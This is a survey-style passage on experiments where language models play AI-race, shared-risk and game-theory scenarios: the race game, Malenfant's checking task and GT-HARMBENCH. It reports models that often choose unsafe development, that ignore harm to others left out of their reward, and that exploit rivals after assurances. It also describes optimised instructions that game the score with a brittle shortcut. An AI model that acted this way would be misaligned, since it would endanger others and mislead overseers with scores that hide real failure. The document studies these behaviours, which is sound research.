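After their experiment with people, Domingos and Han joined a larger team that had language models play the same race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a model decides each round whether an imaginary company develops safely or unsafely. The payoffs for each round (2.4, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6) and the maximum risks of a private setback (10%, 60% and 90%) are the same as in the experiment with people.

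### How models play the race

Seven models each played 30 two-player races against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, unsafe development made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The figure for people was 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk over whole races.

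| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5-nano made few unsafe choices, but it was not responding to the danger, since it chose safety as often at a maximum risk of 10%, where unsafe development yields a higher payoff, as at 90%. The Gemini models responded to the risk but still took a great deal of it. If the maximum risk is 90%, a winner that is unsafe in 70% of rounds has a 63% chance of losing everything.

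Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its average rate of unsafe play was 33%, which implies that it also played mostly safe at 60% risk, where Domingos and Han's evolutionary model had predicted almost entirely unsafe play.

To compare how varied the play was, the team sorted the first five rounds of 760 records, 340 of them from people, into eleven common patterns. The human records included all eleven, but three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records and two covered nearly all of the Claude models' records. The team concludes that models follow more extreme policies than people do. Part of the difference comes from the sampling, because each human record comes from a different person, while all 60 records for a given model come from the same player with much the same instructions.

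Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was much higher than in the two-player race, but adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the increase may not come from the extra competition. The maximum risk again had little effect on either model's choices.

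The description of the company's chief executive affected the models' choices more than the maximum risk did. The six descriptions ranged from very cautious to very bold. Replacing the most cautious with the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano, while raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed it by 1 point. For Gemini 3 Flash, the changes were 63 and 46 points.

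Such a description works as a safety weight expressed in words. It has a strong effect, but it does not specify how much of the prize the executive would give up to avoid a given risk, so it cannot be compared directly with the parameters in the earlier models.

Some of the choices may also reflect poor arithmetic. The team tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model, on its understanding of the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Giving it worked figures for each action raised its unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. In another test, the team told the same game through eight different stories, and the share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The other seven models did not take the comprehension test, so it is unclear whether they weighed the risk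 correctly.

### A weight on the shared outcome

The race game has a model choose for a fictional company, and a setback harms only that company. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead gives agents a task of their own in which one agent's mistake costs the whole team a reward. The two-agent version works as follows:

1. Each agent has a case with four options of different stated values. One option is unsafe, but the agent doesn't know which.
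2. Each agent either answers a separate question, which earns 0.35 if the answer is right, or pays 0.10 to check which option is unsafe in the other agent's case.
3. An agent that has checked can post a warning.
4. Each agent chooses an option in its own case. It earns 0.15 for choosing the most valuable safe option, and each agent earns a further 0.50 if both do so.

In the standard version, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, although the instructions don't mention this. An agent that gets no warning and picks the most valuable option therefore always loses the team reward for both agents.

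Let w be the weight on the team reward, normally 0.50, and c the probability that the other agent checks. If every check leads to a warning that the other agent follows, and an agent without a warning always chooses wrongly, the expected rewards are:

- Check: −0.10 + 0.15c + wc
- Don't check: 0.35 + 0.15c

Checking is better when wc is greater than 0.45. Suppose the other agent checks 70% of the time.

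| | w = 0.50 | w = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for checking | 0.355 | 0.705 |
| Expected reward for not checking | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Chance of the other checking that makes it worthwhile | 90% | 45% |

At the standard weight, the game is a stag hunt, and the risk-dominant outcome is that neither agent checks. Checking becomes risk-dominant above a weight of 0.90. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at weights between 0.30 and 0.45 and a deadlock below 0.30. No weight makes it a harmony game, because an agent that checks alone cannot save the team reward.

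Malenfant varied the weight for five models, with 45 episodes at each value. The table gives the share of opportunities in which each model checked.

| Weight w | Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Deadlock | 0% | 2% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 89% | 3% | 50% | 23% |
| 0.50 | Stag hunt | 100% | 84% | 20% | 38% | 28% |
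| 1.00 | Stag hunt | 100% | 93% | 64% | 48% | 57% |

All five models checked more often at a weight of 1.00 than at 0.20. Sol and Opus started checking more often at around 0.30, where two agents that both check start to earn more than two that don't. An agent interested only in its own reward would not check until the weight reached 0.45. Sol and Opus therefore acted as if they were maximising the pair's total, or as if they expected the other agent to make the same choice.

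More checking did not always make the team safer. Fable's team success was zero at every weight because its checks rarely led to a warning that the other agent used. At a weight of 1.00, only 14% of its opportunities ended in a correct choice based on a warning.

Success also varied widely in separate runs at the standard weight. Sol's teams always succeeded, while Opus's succeeded 78% of the time, Muse's 22%, Nemotron's 20% and Fable's never. Of the fourteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, eight never succeeded and only three beat an agent that acted at random, which succeeded 12% of the time. Random choice does relatively well here because it sometimes passes over the most valuable option. Some models failed because they often didn't answer in the required format. Mistral NeMo 12B did so only 7% of the time.

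Larger teams make checking riskier because all members must choose correctly. With ten agents at the standard weight, checking is worthwhile only if each of the others checks with at least 98.8% probability. Sol still checked 96% of the time, and its teams succeeded in 69% of episodes. Opus checked 90% of the time in pairs but only 15% in groups of ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded.

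These experiments vary how much the agents lose together, but not the underlying danger. The loss is also only a number of points, and in some versions it is smaller than the sum of an agent's other possible rewards. The results may therefore not extend to a loss that is far larger than everything else at stake.

### When the reward leaves out part of the harm

In another experiment, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script that always checked, so the pair succeeded if and only if the model checked. He varied the cost of checking and the model's share of the team reward, so that checking sometimes benefited the pair but left the model worse off.

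Each model made 1,395 choices of this kind. Sol and Nemotron never checked, while Opus checked 46% of the time, Muse 70% and Fable 98%. All five models answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so Fable was not simply miscalculating. In its explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that checking would reduce its reward, then gave priority to preventing the other agent's unsafe choice.

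An agent's behaviour can therefore reflect both the weight written into its reward and a concern for safety it already had. Sol followed the written reward closely. That works well if the reward includes all the harm, but otherwise such an agent ignores harm to others, just as each lab in Gan's model ignores most of the hazard it creates. Fable made up for the harm missing from its reward here, but in the full game at the standard cost it checked only 27% of the time. One difference is that the script made the consequence of not checking certain.

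A higher weight on the shared outcome also doesn't determine how an agent pursues it. Malenfant used GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to increase its score. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, but its checking fell from 51% to almost zero. The new instructions were to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and choose the next one. Success fell to 12.5% when he removed the link between value and danger, and to zero when he made the least valuable option the unsafe one.

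He then developed another method, CREDIT, which compares episodes that look identical but have different unsafe options. It rewards a check only if, in all of those episodes, checking leads to a better result than not checking. With these instructions, Muse checked every time and its teams always succeeded, wherever the danger lay. A reward for avoiding a catastrophe can thus produce a shortcut that works only while the danger follows a familiar pattern, and good training results would not reveal the problem.

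### Recommending an action in a story

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use fictional decision-makers, in 1,535 short stories. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved several parties and matched each to one or more of six games. It then wrote a story for every match and graded each story for realism and fit with the game. A program confirmed that the payoffs in all but five of the remaining stories had the right order.

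In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The model receives the story from each side and recommends an action for each. The table gives the share of stories in which the two recommendations produced the highest total payoff, averaged over 15 models.

| Game | Stories | Best joint outcome | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
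| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36–92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20–85% |
| Coordination (any match is equally good) | 180 | 80% | 50–92% |
| Battle of the Sexes (each side prefers a different match) | 141 | 47% | 23–68% |
| No Conflict (one action is best for both) | 28 | 100% | 96–100% |

In Chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the worst outcome for each side, even worse than holding back alone, so the best reply to a racing rival is to hold back. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the best joint outcome in 8% of prisoner's dilemmas and 87% of Chicken stories, and GPT-5.1 did so in 44% and 89%. This comparison is the benchmark's closest test of greater shared danger, and it suggests that many models hold back when a race would be disastrous. But Cobben and colleagues did not vary the loss alone, so other differences between the stories may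 explain part of the gap.

The stag hunt results are harder to interpret as a lack of restraint. In the template for these stories, the better joint action is risky with a high reward and the alternative is safe, so a cautious model can score badly. GPT-5.2 found the best joint outcome in 31% of stag hunts but 59% of prisoner's dilemmas, although only the stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate.

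Wording also changed the recommendations. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, models chose the equilibrium of mutual racing about 91% of the time. Much of the restraint in the original versions therefore came from the description of what was at stake. The race game and Malenfant's task both state their payoffs in numbers, so they may encourage more self-interested choices than a realistic situation would.

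The scores are fairly stable for a given model and wording. Thirteen models repeated a sample of the stories five times and made their usual choice in 92% of cases. The other two, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, were no longer available for the repeat, and developers have since released newer models than any in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5's 98% in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of how its successors would choose, particularly when they act for themselves. Cobben and colleagues note that they tested only the advice models give to someone else, not how models behave as autonomous agents.

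They also used six models to test ways to improve the outcomes. A recommendation from a trusted mediator worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to 93%. However, the mediator told each side which action to take, so the result partly measures whether models follow advice.

Assurances about the other side sometimes backfired. In the Chicken stories, both sides chose the aggressive action in 6% of cases without any assurance. This rose to 26% when each side received a message that the other would hold back, and to 38% when each learned that a binding contract committed the other to do so. Each side tried to take advantage of a rival it expected to yield.
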